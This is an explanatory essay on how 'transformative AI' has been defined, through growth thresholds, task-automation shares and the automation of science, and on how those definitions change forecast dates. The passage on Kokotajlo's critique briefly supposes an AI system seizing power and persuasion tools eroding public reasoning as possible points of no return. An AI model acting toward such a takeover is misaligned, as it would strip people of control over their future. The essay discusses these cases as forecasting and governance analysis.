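# Defining transformative AI: when forecasting debates need a shared definition and when a working definition is enough

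## What does "transformative AI" mean, and why was the term coined?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and researchers who forecast AI or study its governance soon adopted it. Many of them use it in timelines, which are forecasts, usually given as probabilities, of when a given kind of AI will arrive. Unlike the better-known term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which refers to a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, TAI is defined by the size of its effect on the world, though people who use the term disagree about how large that effect must be.

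Forecasts of TAI can refer to different events. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) put the probability of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more, while *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) considered it plausible that TAI would arrive "over the next decade". A person could accept both forecasts, even though the second looks bolder, because Karnofsky meant a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone meant something on the scale of electricity. This raises the question of whether forecasters must agree on a single meaning before they debate timelines, or whether each of them only needs to say which event they have in mind.

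### A term for choosing what to fund

The term's original purpose was to help decide where to give money. Open Philanthropy practises "hits-based giving", which accepts a high chance of failure for the sake of a few very large successes. Karnofsky therefore asked how many people a cause affects and how deeply, and also what its most extreme scenarios would look like, even if they were unlikely. In US policy, his organisation had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he wanted a broader comparison, so he asked whether anything in the field could match the most significant developments in history. He expected the answer to be "no" for most causes, but saw a serious possibility of "yes" for AI.

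Karnofsky was thinking of the agricultural (neolithic) revolution and the industrial revolution, which he believed permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Both happened within roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, and applied human intelligence drove much of both. He concluded that it would be a mistake to dismiss a third such event as unprecedented. He set aside debates about whether a machine would be conscious or have emotions, because a grantmaker can assess the size of the stakes without resolving them.

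His short definition is the one that most later writers quote: TAI is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to" the agricultural or the industrial revolution, or an even more significant one. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a detailed definition, under which AI qualifies if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology ultimately gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
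- AI systems that could do, without help and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or for over half of total world wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre, if it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The description about jobs concerns ability and cost, so an investigator could in principle test it as soon as such systems existed. The other descriptions depend on how history turns out, since nobody can tell in advance which technology people will credit with a revolution.

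Karnofsky called the detailed definition "far from precise" and pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, if AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 for about what human workers cost, but governments forbade employers to use it, it would satisfy the detailed definition but transform very little. Conversely, AI that multiplied the output of human researchers while still depending on them for part of the work might set off a new industrial revolution, and so satisfy the short definition, without clearly fitting any of the detailed definition's three descriptions. Karnofsky accepted such gaps. He thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one, and he wanted the detail partly to help readers imagine how they might later judge for themselves whether TAI had arrived. People betting on the outcome would need a more precise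 definition.

Karnofsky regarded his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years as moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. He had seen no data or arguments that would justify confidence about timelines, and his view rested on many undocumented conversations, above all with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three early-career researchers who advised him. But he needed only a lower bound, because he was deciding whether the chance was large enough to make AI a priority. Whether the likeliest date was 2040 or 2070 hardly mattered for that decision, and the looseness of his description of the event mattered little for the forecast.

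### Effects and abilities

Karnofsky compared his term with three others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Wikipedia at the time defined AGI as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from expert surveys, meant AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults, used a stricter definition of HLMI, under which machines must do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task.

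All of these terms describe what a machine can do, whereas TAI describes its effect on the world. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* makes the same distinction. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and also separates terms based on a system's form from terms based on its impact on society. The institute recommends asking what a definition is for rather than looking for the best one. Definitions of form work well for people who want to build AI, but Karnofsky wanted to study its consequences, and definitions of impact work better for that.

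He also wanted a term that was mostly less restrictive than superintelligence, AGI or HLMI. AI that met any of those definitions would probably be transformative, but transformative AI might meet none of them, because its impact could come from a fairly small number of areas in which it outperformed people. One of his examples was a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technological development as much as the industrial revolution did. Another was a leap in surveillance, once machines had cut the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. He left open whether the surveillance case would count, since that would depend on how it played out.

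Karnofsky included such cases because their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention, and because his forecast relied on there being many paths to TAI, some of which do not require replicating most functions of the human brain. The broad definition also let him use forecasts of HLMI as evidence. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). Since HLMI is mostly the narrower category, a given chance of HLMI suggests at least about the same chance of TAI. He had major reservations about the survey because he suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff, but the inference from HLMI to TAI is sound as long as HLMI would transform the world.

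That last condition illustrates a drawback of defining AI by its effects. A forecast of AGI is mainly about technology, while a forecast of TAI, on the short definition, is also about prices, laws and how fast firms and armies adopt new tools. Two people who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2035 can give different dates for TAI because one expects slower adoption. Effects also take time to unfold, so the forecaster has to specify when in that process TAI counts as having arrived.

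### The size of the change and the moment it counts

Three years after the term appeared, Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition understandably misunderstood it. He partly blamed the popularity of the phrase "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but typically refers to a much smaller change. His evidence was his organisation's own experience, not a survey of readers. Still, the misreading is natural, because people who have heard many technologies described as revolutionary will discount the word.

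To show what he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The agricultural revolution is missing because it mostly predates records. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the "2nd and 3rd industrial revolutions". A technology can therefore reorganise whole industries and still fall far short of being transformative in this sense.

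In a footnote, Muehlhauser clarified the timing of the 2016 forecast, which he restated as a chance of at least 10% that TAI would be "developed by 2036". Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the impact to be realised by then, but it saw a decent chance that developments in AI over the next few decades would have more or less "locked in" an impact of that size. He compared this to 1810, when the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may already have been essentially guaranteed, although most of it had not yet reached the world.

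On this reading, the forecast could come true in a year when the economy looks ordinary. Unremarkable growth figures in 2036 would not refute it, and its defenders would struggle to prove it, because nobody can observe lock-in directly. Decades may separate the building of the system, the point when its consequences become unavoidable, and the point when they show up in people's lives. Forecasters who use Karnofsky's exact definition can therefore be predicting the dates of different events.

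Open Philanthropy, which started using the term, has since changed how it uses it. A staff overview (Open Philanthropy, 2024) introduced transformative AI as "systems that could match or surpass human intelligence", which emphasises abilities. The term has also become more prominent there. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that the programme on Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence would be renamed Navigating Transformative AI.

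### How other writers changed the wording

The political scientist Allan Dafoe deliberately set a lower threshold. In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda, he quoted the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions and agreed that AI could well reach that scale this century. But he defined transformative AI as AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". In a footnote, he explained that he meant impacts of intermediate magnitude, above the mundane reorganisation of industries and below what he called "revolutionary impacts".

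Dafoe acknowledged that a wider concept lets researchers join the general conversation about AI, which is mostly not about revolutionary change, but may distract them from the most important impacts and dilute their efforts. He chose a concept of middling breadth, partly because large changes can start small. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. His choice is reasonable for someone who wants to recruit a field of researchers and point them at early signs, though it would have been less useful to a funder looking for the most extreme scenarios.

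In the same year, the term appeared in a military journal with a different meaning. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, placed AI on a continuum from narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, to superintelligent AGI. Transformative AI sat between them, perhaps closer to AGI, as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence". He cited a set of slides by Dafoe for this, but Horowitz's definition covers only the AI's abilities and leaves out its effects on the world.

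Read literally, Horowitz's definition already covers a general-purpose chatbot that drafts letters, translates and writes code, because such a chatbot goes beyond a narrow task. But it excludes a superintelligence that remade the world economy, because Horowitz placed superintelligence beyond the transformative range. For Karnofsky, that superintelligence would be the clearest case of transformative AI. This matters little to Horowitz's article, because he was writing about narrow AI and needed the term only to identify what he was leaving out.

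Zhang and Dafoe returned to the higher bar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote them as defining TAI as advanced systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". This wording drops the agricultural revolution, and "may be" is a weaker condition than "precipitates", since a system can have the potential for such an impact and never realise it. Dafoe thus put his name to two definitions with different bars within about five months.

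### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared these four wordings and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, what counts as a "radical" change in welfare, or what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. They drew on economic history to identify three properties for describing a technological transformation.

They treated irreversibility as essential to any transformation. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Societies depend so heavily on electricity that trying to abolish it would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. Nuclear weapons have permanently altered the calculations of great powers. Beyond this minimum, transformations vary in breadth (the range of areas of life they touch) and extremity (the size of the change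 relative to its period). Electricity altered nearly everything people do, while nuclear technology affected a few domains such as warfare and infrastructure. Neither changed measures of health, wealth and energy use as much as the industrial revolution did.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used these properties to define three levels. To qualify for a level, a technology needs only the potential to bring about the change that defines it. They offered the AI technologies as plausible illustrations and did not claim that AI must pass through the levels in order.

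| Level | Change it could bring about | Historical analogue | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Wider use of existing surveillance tools; drone swarms |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life; a general rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Larger language models; systems that learn to make decisions from stored data |
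| Radically transformative AI | As broad as that, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that people had thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do the majority of economically relevant tasks |

The scheme has weaknesses. A change can be irreversible without being important. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard, which is very hard to replace but has hardly changed civilisation. The narrow level sets no minimum size for the change, so many ordinary technologies might qualify. The two also assumed, for practical reasons, that breadth and extremity rise together, which leaves no separate place for a technology whose effects are extreme but confined to one domain, as those of nuclear weapons arguably are. They conceded that surveillance might belong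 higher on the scale if it led to robust authoritarianism, as might autonomous weapons if they led to an unprecedented war between great powers.

This scheme's labels do not match Karnofsky's, which is a serious problem for comparing timelines. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare their middle level, plain "transformative AI", to electricity, which they hold did not, on its own, change civilisation as the two revolutions did. This level therefore requires less change than what Karnofsky calls transformative AI, which corresponds to their "radically transformative AI". They gave the middle level the plain name because many people think that change on the scale of the industrial revolution is centuries away or impossible, but are willing to discuss a milder notion. As a result, a reader who sees "TAI within a decade" in one paper and "TAI by 2036" in another cannot compare the two without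 checking the definitions.

Karnofsky gave a working definition, which is a meaning that someone states for one purpose and that others need not adopt. A shared definition is one that all parties to a debate, bet, survey or contract accept as binding. Operationalising a vague term means replacing it with something that people can observe or measure, and the clause about half of world wages partly does this. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened, and none of these writers drew up any.

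## How has the term been turned into something measurable?

Writers who needed something more precise than Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution have tried to replace it with a quantity. Some use economic growth and others use the share of human work that machines can do, while Karnofsky later turned to the automation of science. Such a measure is useful only if people can check whether the world has reached its threshold, and if reaching it roughly coincides with the change they care about. Critics have mostly objected to the growth measures, which are the most exact.

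### Tenfold growth

The best-known threshold comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra defined transformative AI as software with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory" as the industrial revolution, and measured that impact by growth in gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output in a year. GWP grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, ten times as fast. By analogy, she took transformative AI to be software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster again, assuming people used it everywhere it would be profitable.

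The world economy was growing at 2–3% a year when she wrote, so her threshold was 20–30% a year. Doubling times show how extreme this is. An economy growing at a rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large after *t* years, so it has doubled when (1 + *g*)^*t* = 2, which gives *t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
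|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | World before 1700 | 693 years | 1.01 |
| 1% | World after 1850 | 70 years | 1.10 |
| 3% | Upper figure for 2020 | 23 years | 1.34 |
| 20% | Ten times 2% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | Ten times 3% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

At 30% annual growth, the world economy would double three times in about eight years, compared with about 70 years at 3%. Cotra called 30% a very extreme standard, and noted that most economists thought even 6% growth implausible this century.

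The tenfold figure depends on measuring the industrial revolution's effect as a ratio. The industrial revolution multiplied the growth rate by ten but added only 0.9 percentage points. If Cotra had matched the difference instead, AI that raised growth from 3% to 3.9% would have qualified, and the world economy has grown that fast before without AI. The ratio seems the better choice for a term meant to identify something historic, but it is also the main reason the threshold is so high.

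The condition about profitable use makes Cotra's definition about what the software could do, so slow adoption does not postpone the arrival of TAI. The drawback is that no statistical office could confirm the arrival, because statisticians measure the growth that happened, and her definition requires estimating the growth that would have happened if every firm that stood to gain had adopted the software. In *AGI Horizons*, on the forecasting website Metaculus, the user nostramus quoted her definition as a more concrete way to classify AI systems than the usual definitions of AGI. A forecaster who wanted an observable event could wait for published figures to show growth of 20%, but that could happen years after the software exists.

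### Faster productivity growth

Economists who took up the term in 2025 set a lower threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines TAI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). TFP growth is the part of economic growth that remains after economists have accounted for longer working hours and a larger stock of machines, buildings and software. RAND, an American research organisation, says economists generally treat TFP as the best proxy for technological progress.

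If a country's TFP has historically grown by 1% a year, the threshold there is 3–5% a year. Total output would grow somewhat faster, because higher productivity also encourages investment, but its growth would still be far below Cotra's 20–30%. An economy could therefore meet this definition but not Cotra's. The threshold is also imprecise, because "three to five times" is a range and the historical average depends on the country and decades chosen.

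This definition is easier to check than Cotra's because statistical agencies already publish productivity figures, but it is hard to work out what caused a rise. A paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank, examined a recent increase in US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. The acceleration began when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy, and its start coincided with a burst of job changes and new businesses as the pandemic receded. AI could have begun to contribute since then, and the longer the acceleration lasts, the more plausible it is that AI is an important driver. Even if the whole increase appeared in TFP and AI had caused all of it, growth would have risen to about one and a half times its earlier rate, half of what the lowest version of the threshold requires.

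Productivity figures may also respond late. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites earlier work on a "productivity J-curve". When a general-purpose technology arrives, firms first spend heavily on reorganising themselves and training their staff. Much of this investment goes unmeasured, so the gains show up in the statistics only later. Firms may also start reorganising long after the AI is good enough, so TFP growth may not triple until well after that point.

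For a conference at Stanford in September 2025, the same three economists used a description with no growth rate in it. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to assume something like the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: millions of systems, each at or above the level of the best human minds in virtually every cognitive domain, and each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The contributors had to work out the economic consequences, and a definition that included a growth rate would have settled part of the answer in advance.

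### Shares of human work

Other definitions are based on how much work AI can do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) defined TAI as AI that "significantly transforms society by replacing humans" for 50% or more of economically useful work. They acknowledged that researchers in AI strategy had reached no consensus on how much change should count as transformative. Their definition covers both a single general machine and a collection of specialised ones, and they worried that this ambiguity would make TAI hard to forecast.

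Gruetzemacher and his co-authors surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 without mentioning TAI or AGI, and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI would feasibly be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. For the 90% and 99% thresholds, respondents gave separate forecasts for specialised systems working collectively and for a single broadly capable system. The researchers asked about tasks instead of jobs because a system might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer.

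This gave the respondents something definite to forecast, though it didn't quite match the definition. The definition refers to AI that transforms society by replacing people, while the questions were about what it would be feasible to automate. A respondent could expect machines to be capable of half of all paid tasks in ten years and still doubt that employers would use them for close to half.

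Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, took more care over what it means for AI to be able to do a task. He wanted to estimate the speed of "takeoff", the passage from AI with a massive economic impact to AI that can do all cognitive work. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100%. Three details do most of the work in this definition:

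- A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. It includes the part of a plumber's work that consists of interpreting what he sees.
- Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020, so automating a well-paid and common task moves the total more than automating a rare one.
- AI could "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority. To *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for everyone who now does it.

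Davidson also expressed the starting point in money. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it paid for labour, so automating 20% of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He admitted that 20% was fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the impact might already be close to transformative.

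He had considered measuring takeoff by economic growth instead, for instance from the year when output grows by 5% to the year when it grows by 30%. Growth is easy to measure, but he preferred tasks because bottlenecks could delay or suppress the effect on growth of even explosive progress in AI. He recognised that tasks have drawbacks too. The share of tasks that AI can perform is hard to establish and depends on how much the AI costs to run, and the economy keeps producing new tasks.

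AI's share of human work is hard to measure even without forecasting, and two careful attempts came out more than twentyfold apart. The median respondent to Gruetzemacher's survey thought that AI could feasibly automate 21.5% of human tasks in 2018. Davidson, writing several years later, put the share that AI could readily automate below 1%. He inferred this from estimates that valued the AI market at $10–100 billion, when automating 1% of cognitive work should add about $500 billion a year to output. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since "feasibly" is a weaker condition than "readily", which requires automation to be profitable, achievable within a year, and possible with the computing power available.

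*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and existential risk, defines TAI as a suite of algorithms with which unaided machines could perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The paper concedes that the exact definition "may be somewhat fuzzy". Requiring every task avoids an arbitrary threshold such as 20% or 50%, but a single occupation that machines had not mastered could then delay the arrival of TAI, even if they did nearly everything else.

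### The automation of science

In a series of posts in 2021, Karnofsky mostly used a looser definition than his original one. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he described TAI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". To make this more concrete, he focused on PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

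The idea extends the first description in his 2016 definition but no longer depends on historians crediting one technology with a revolution. It also adds a mechanism by which AI that could do research could improve the technology it depends on, and this feedback might produce growth far beyond anything in the past.

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who commented on the series, pointed out that Karnofsky had not stated how large the speed-up must be. It might be marginal or several orders of magnitude. Full automation also doesn't guarantee a sudden jump. Computers already do most of the calculation and simulation in science, and a researcher from an earlier century might think we had automated nearly all of it. Going from 90% to 99% automation could take years, with growth continuing at a familiar rate. Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make science progress dramatically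 faster than ever before, though he granted that this was not self-evident or tightly proven.

More recent economics gives Vinding's doubt some support. In the 2025 conference volume, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, Benjamin Jones shows that even with unlimited machine intelligence, research would still depend on physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption, all of which take time. PASTA may avoid part of this objection, since it requires AI to automate experiments too, but an automated experiment would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. PASTA therefore works better as a description of a cause to look out for than as a threshold, because two observers could agree that AI was doing nearly all research and disagree about whether it had transformed anything.

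### One system, three dates

Some of these definitions require only that AI could cause a transformation, while others require that it is causing one. Historians tend to use a still stricter test, which is whether it has caused one. The choice of test can change the date on which the same system qualifies by several years.

Forecasters who predict the same events can give different dates for TAI because they define it differently. Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in 2030 that could run most offices, factories and research centres at a profit, and that using it wherever it was profitable would raise world growth to 25% a year. On Cotra's definition, TAI arrives in 2030, even though growth that year is still 3%. Firms then spend several years rewriting their procedures, building robots and applying for permits, and the world economy first grows by 25% in 2034. If AI must be causing the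 acceleration to count as transformative, TAI arrives in 2034, though the growth figures won't be available until 2035. If AI must have already caused a transition, meaning that the economy has doubled at the new rate, TAI arrives in 2037, because doubling takes 3.1 years at 25% a year.

Davidson's thresholds and PASTA, like Cotra's definition, concern what AI could do. The 2025 research agenda and Gruetzemacher's 50% definition require effects that are already under way. The 2030 system might also never have such effects, because its makers could replace it in 2031 and its successors could drive the growth of 2034. A definition based on what AI "has caused" would then apply to a different system as well as a different year.

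### Could the decisive moment come before the growth?

By the end of 2020, Cotra's definition was common enough that Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, called it the standard one in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020). He thought it directed forecasters to the wrong event. In his view, people who worry about AI should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce AI's risks. That point might come when an AI system seizes power, or when people have made mistakes they can no longer correct.

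Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of advances in AI, but each would follow from its own set of abilities and after its own delay. The two sets of abilities might not appear together, and the delays might differ, so Kokotajlo placed the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to coincide. He thought it reasonably likely that the point of no return would come first, but accepted that it might come years after growth had accelerated.

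He listed many ways it could come first. Firms might need years to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals, while a political or military takeover could be quicker (Cortés conquered Mexico in two years). Superpowers in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market. Persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer solve AI safety. Or the first sufficiently clever AI might cost $10,000 per hour of thought, too much for ordinary business but affordable for someone who wants to control a government.

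Cotra's condition about profitable use deals with some of these cases. If governments hoard an AI that would otherwise multiply growth by ten, or if factories take years to build, TAI has already arrived on her definition, even though GWP has not changed. Kokotajlo himself thought her definition much better than one that dates TAI to the first year world output doubles. His argument is stronger where the dangerous AI could not multiply growth even if everyone who could profit from it used it, as with the AI that costs $10,000 an hour and the persuasion tools. In these cases, Cotra's definition gives a date after the point of no return, or no date at all.

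In a later comment, Kokotajlo reported a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed growth rates as a measure of takeoff. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because he thought AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier products, so firms could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. In the same thread, Matthew Barnett supported the opposite view by quoting a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that steam engines, dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring, and that a new general-purpose technology may at first reduce output and employment.

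Kokotajlo also appealed to history. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was fairly clear whose culture would spread across the world. Yet world growth accelerated only around 1850. A reader replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate was historically fast. A population growing at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have multiplied some 4,000 times, while standard estimates for the world are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his view less than he had thought, and agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better signal than world output.

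A second version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, adds replies to other objections. One objection was that GWP is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo answered that he preferred a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of something else, and he thought the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy. Another objection was that there are many more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. Kokotajlo replied that noticeably faster growth might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might well be able to do enough of them to make at least one catastrophe possible. The 30% is a guess, and the reply does not establish which event is more likely to come first, but it does show that usefulness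 in many small areas would not necessarily give early warning.

I don't think this evidence settles the dispute, because neither side offers much more than analogies and scenarios. But for choosing a definition, Kokotajlo only needs to show that the gap could be large, and Christiano's reply doesn't rule that out.

### What the wording leaves in and out

In his comments on Karnofsky's series, Vinding also asked whether the definitions of TAI would let people keep score, a test he associated with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on forecasting accuracy. He thought that a "qualitatively different future" and an impact as profound as the industrial revolution's both failed. The world economy almost tripled between about 1760 and 1840, and it grew roughly 30-fold between 1940 and 2020, while a superpower fell and another rose. Someone could therefore argue that the computer age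 had already matched the industrial revolution, and that existing software had helped cause the change.

Cotra's growth threshold rules out this example. Growing 30-fold in 80 years takes about 4.3% a year, which is several times the rate of the late nineteenth century but far less than ten times. But Vinding thought the threshold excluded too much. He imagined a world economy that grows by only 1% a year for 150 years, ending up about 4.4 times as large, while software gradually takes over and permanently fixes the values that govern society. Most people would call this outcome transformative, and it includes much of what they fear from AI, yet growth would have slowed. He also argued that if growth did rise tenfold while software remained a small but essential part of the economy, it would be unclear whether the software had caused the acceleration.

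Karnofsky accepted much of this. He agreed that TAI was "quite vague" and not something he could give to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. But he thought the term referred to something important, and he knew of no better way to describe it. He preferred Cotra's version, whose footnote acknowledged that AI could be transformative without affecting growth in the way described. Vinding, unsatisfied, asked why a term unsuitable for forecasts that anyone could score was suitable for Karnofsky's own project of forecasting the year when TAI would be developed.

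If the growth figure only illustrates what Cotra means, as in Karnofsky's footnote defence, then a slow but permanent takeover can count as TAI, and Vinding's example doesn't refute the definition. But then no growth rate can establish whether TAI has arrived. If the figure is binding, the forecast can be scored, at least in principle, but the slow takeover doesn't count. A forecaster who uses Cotra's definition should therefore say which reading applies.

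### Growth for whom?

The economist Anton Korinek doubted that GWP would reflect the change at all. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of an earlier report by Davidson on whether world growth could reach 30% a year by 2100, he asked, "growth in what?" Gross domestic product counts final goods, which are the things people consume and the capital goods, such as server farms, that help produce them. Much of what an AI system uses, including energy and server maintenance, counts as an intermediate good, so it does not add to the total. If AI drove up the price of energy, human output in real terms might even fall.

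Korinek illustrated this with two islands, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs whose technology improves twofold every year. The humans sell oil to the AIs and receive amazing services in return, but these services make up a small part of what they consume, and energy becomes more expensive. So human GDP rises modestly while AI GDP almost doubles each year, and the humans see only their own figures. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios. It is more radical than a delay in the statistics because the two economies could continue this way indefinitely. Five years later he co-wrote the research agenda that defines TAI by productivity growth. That definition would face a similar difficulty if statisticians measured only the human island.

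In the analogy, human statisticians cannot see the AI island, but on Earth they would see at least its buildings. An AI economy that doubled every year would presumably need a great many server farms and power stations, which are capital goods. According to the Economic Innovation Group paper, spending on AI infrastructure was already clearly visible in aggregate investment statistics by 2025. Korinek's scenario is therefore most plausible if AI becomes more productive mainly through better software, or if its owners build in places that national accounts don't cover.

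Economists still disagree about this. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that once machines can do all work, output could grow as fast as computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20–30% a year. This matches Cotra's range, though the paper reaches it differently, and it notes that energy, cooling and the limits of chip-making could slow growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), by contrast, includes a scenario close to Korinek's, in which a relatively stagnant human economy continues alongside a booming and increasingly self-contained AI economy.

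Standard GDP accounting could miss a transformation even without a separate AI economy. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, whose chapter Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* gives an example in which machines automate everything, new goods appear, and measured GDP grows by only about 1.5% a year. The example deliberately excludes the usual complaint that statisticians undervalue new products when they first go on sale. A toy model cannot show that this will happen, but it does show that full automation does not necessarily imply explosive GDP growth. Even if AI eventually does every job, a definition of TAI based on automation could therefore be met while one based on GDP growth is not.

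The main definitions compare as follows.

| Definition | What someone would have to observe | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | World growth if people used the software wherever profitable | Ten times the current rate, or 20–30% a year | Nobody can observe the growth that full use would bring |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Growth of total factor productivity | At least 3–5 times the historical average | Gains may appear late, and the figures do not identify AI as the cause |
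| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Share of economically useful work in which AI replaces humans | 50% or more | The survey behind it measured feasibility, not replacement |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | Share of cognitive tasks, by 2020 value, that AI could readily automate | 20% at the start of takeoff, 100% at the end | The starting point is arbitrary, and tasks change over time |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Machine performance on economically valuable tasks | Better than humans at every task | One stubborn task postpones TAI |
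| PASTA, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* | Human activities needed to advance science and technology | AI can do essentially all of them | Karnofsky set no minimum for the speed-up |

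## How much do forecasts move when the definition changes?

Two timelines can differ because the forecasters have different events in mind, disagree about the future, or were asked the question in different forms. Measuring the effect of the definition alone requires changing the definition and keeping everything else the same. A survey of AI researchers comes fairly close, because respondents were randomly assigned to questions.

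### One survey, two definitions

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran the survey in October 2023. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 15% took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers of these 2,778 researchers. To cover more topics while keeping the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of respondents.

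They asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything. One group, of 1,714 people, forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a separate group of 774 forecast the full automation of labour. The definitions were as follows:

- HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labour exists "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation reaches that point when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". It is enough that someone could build such machines.

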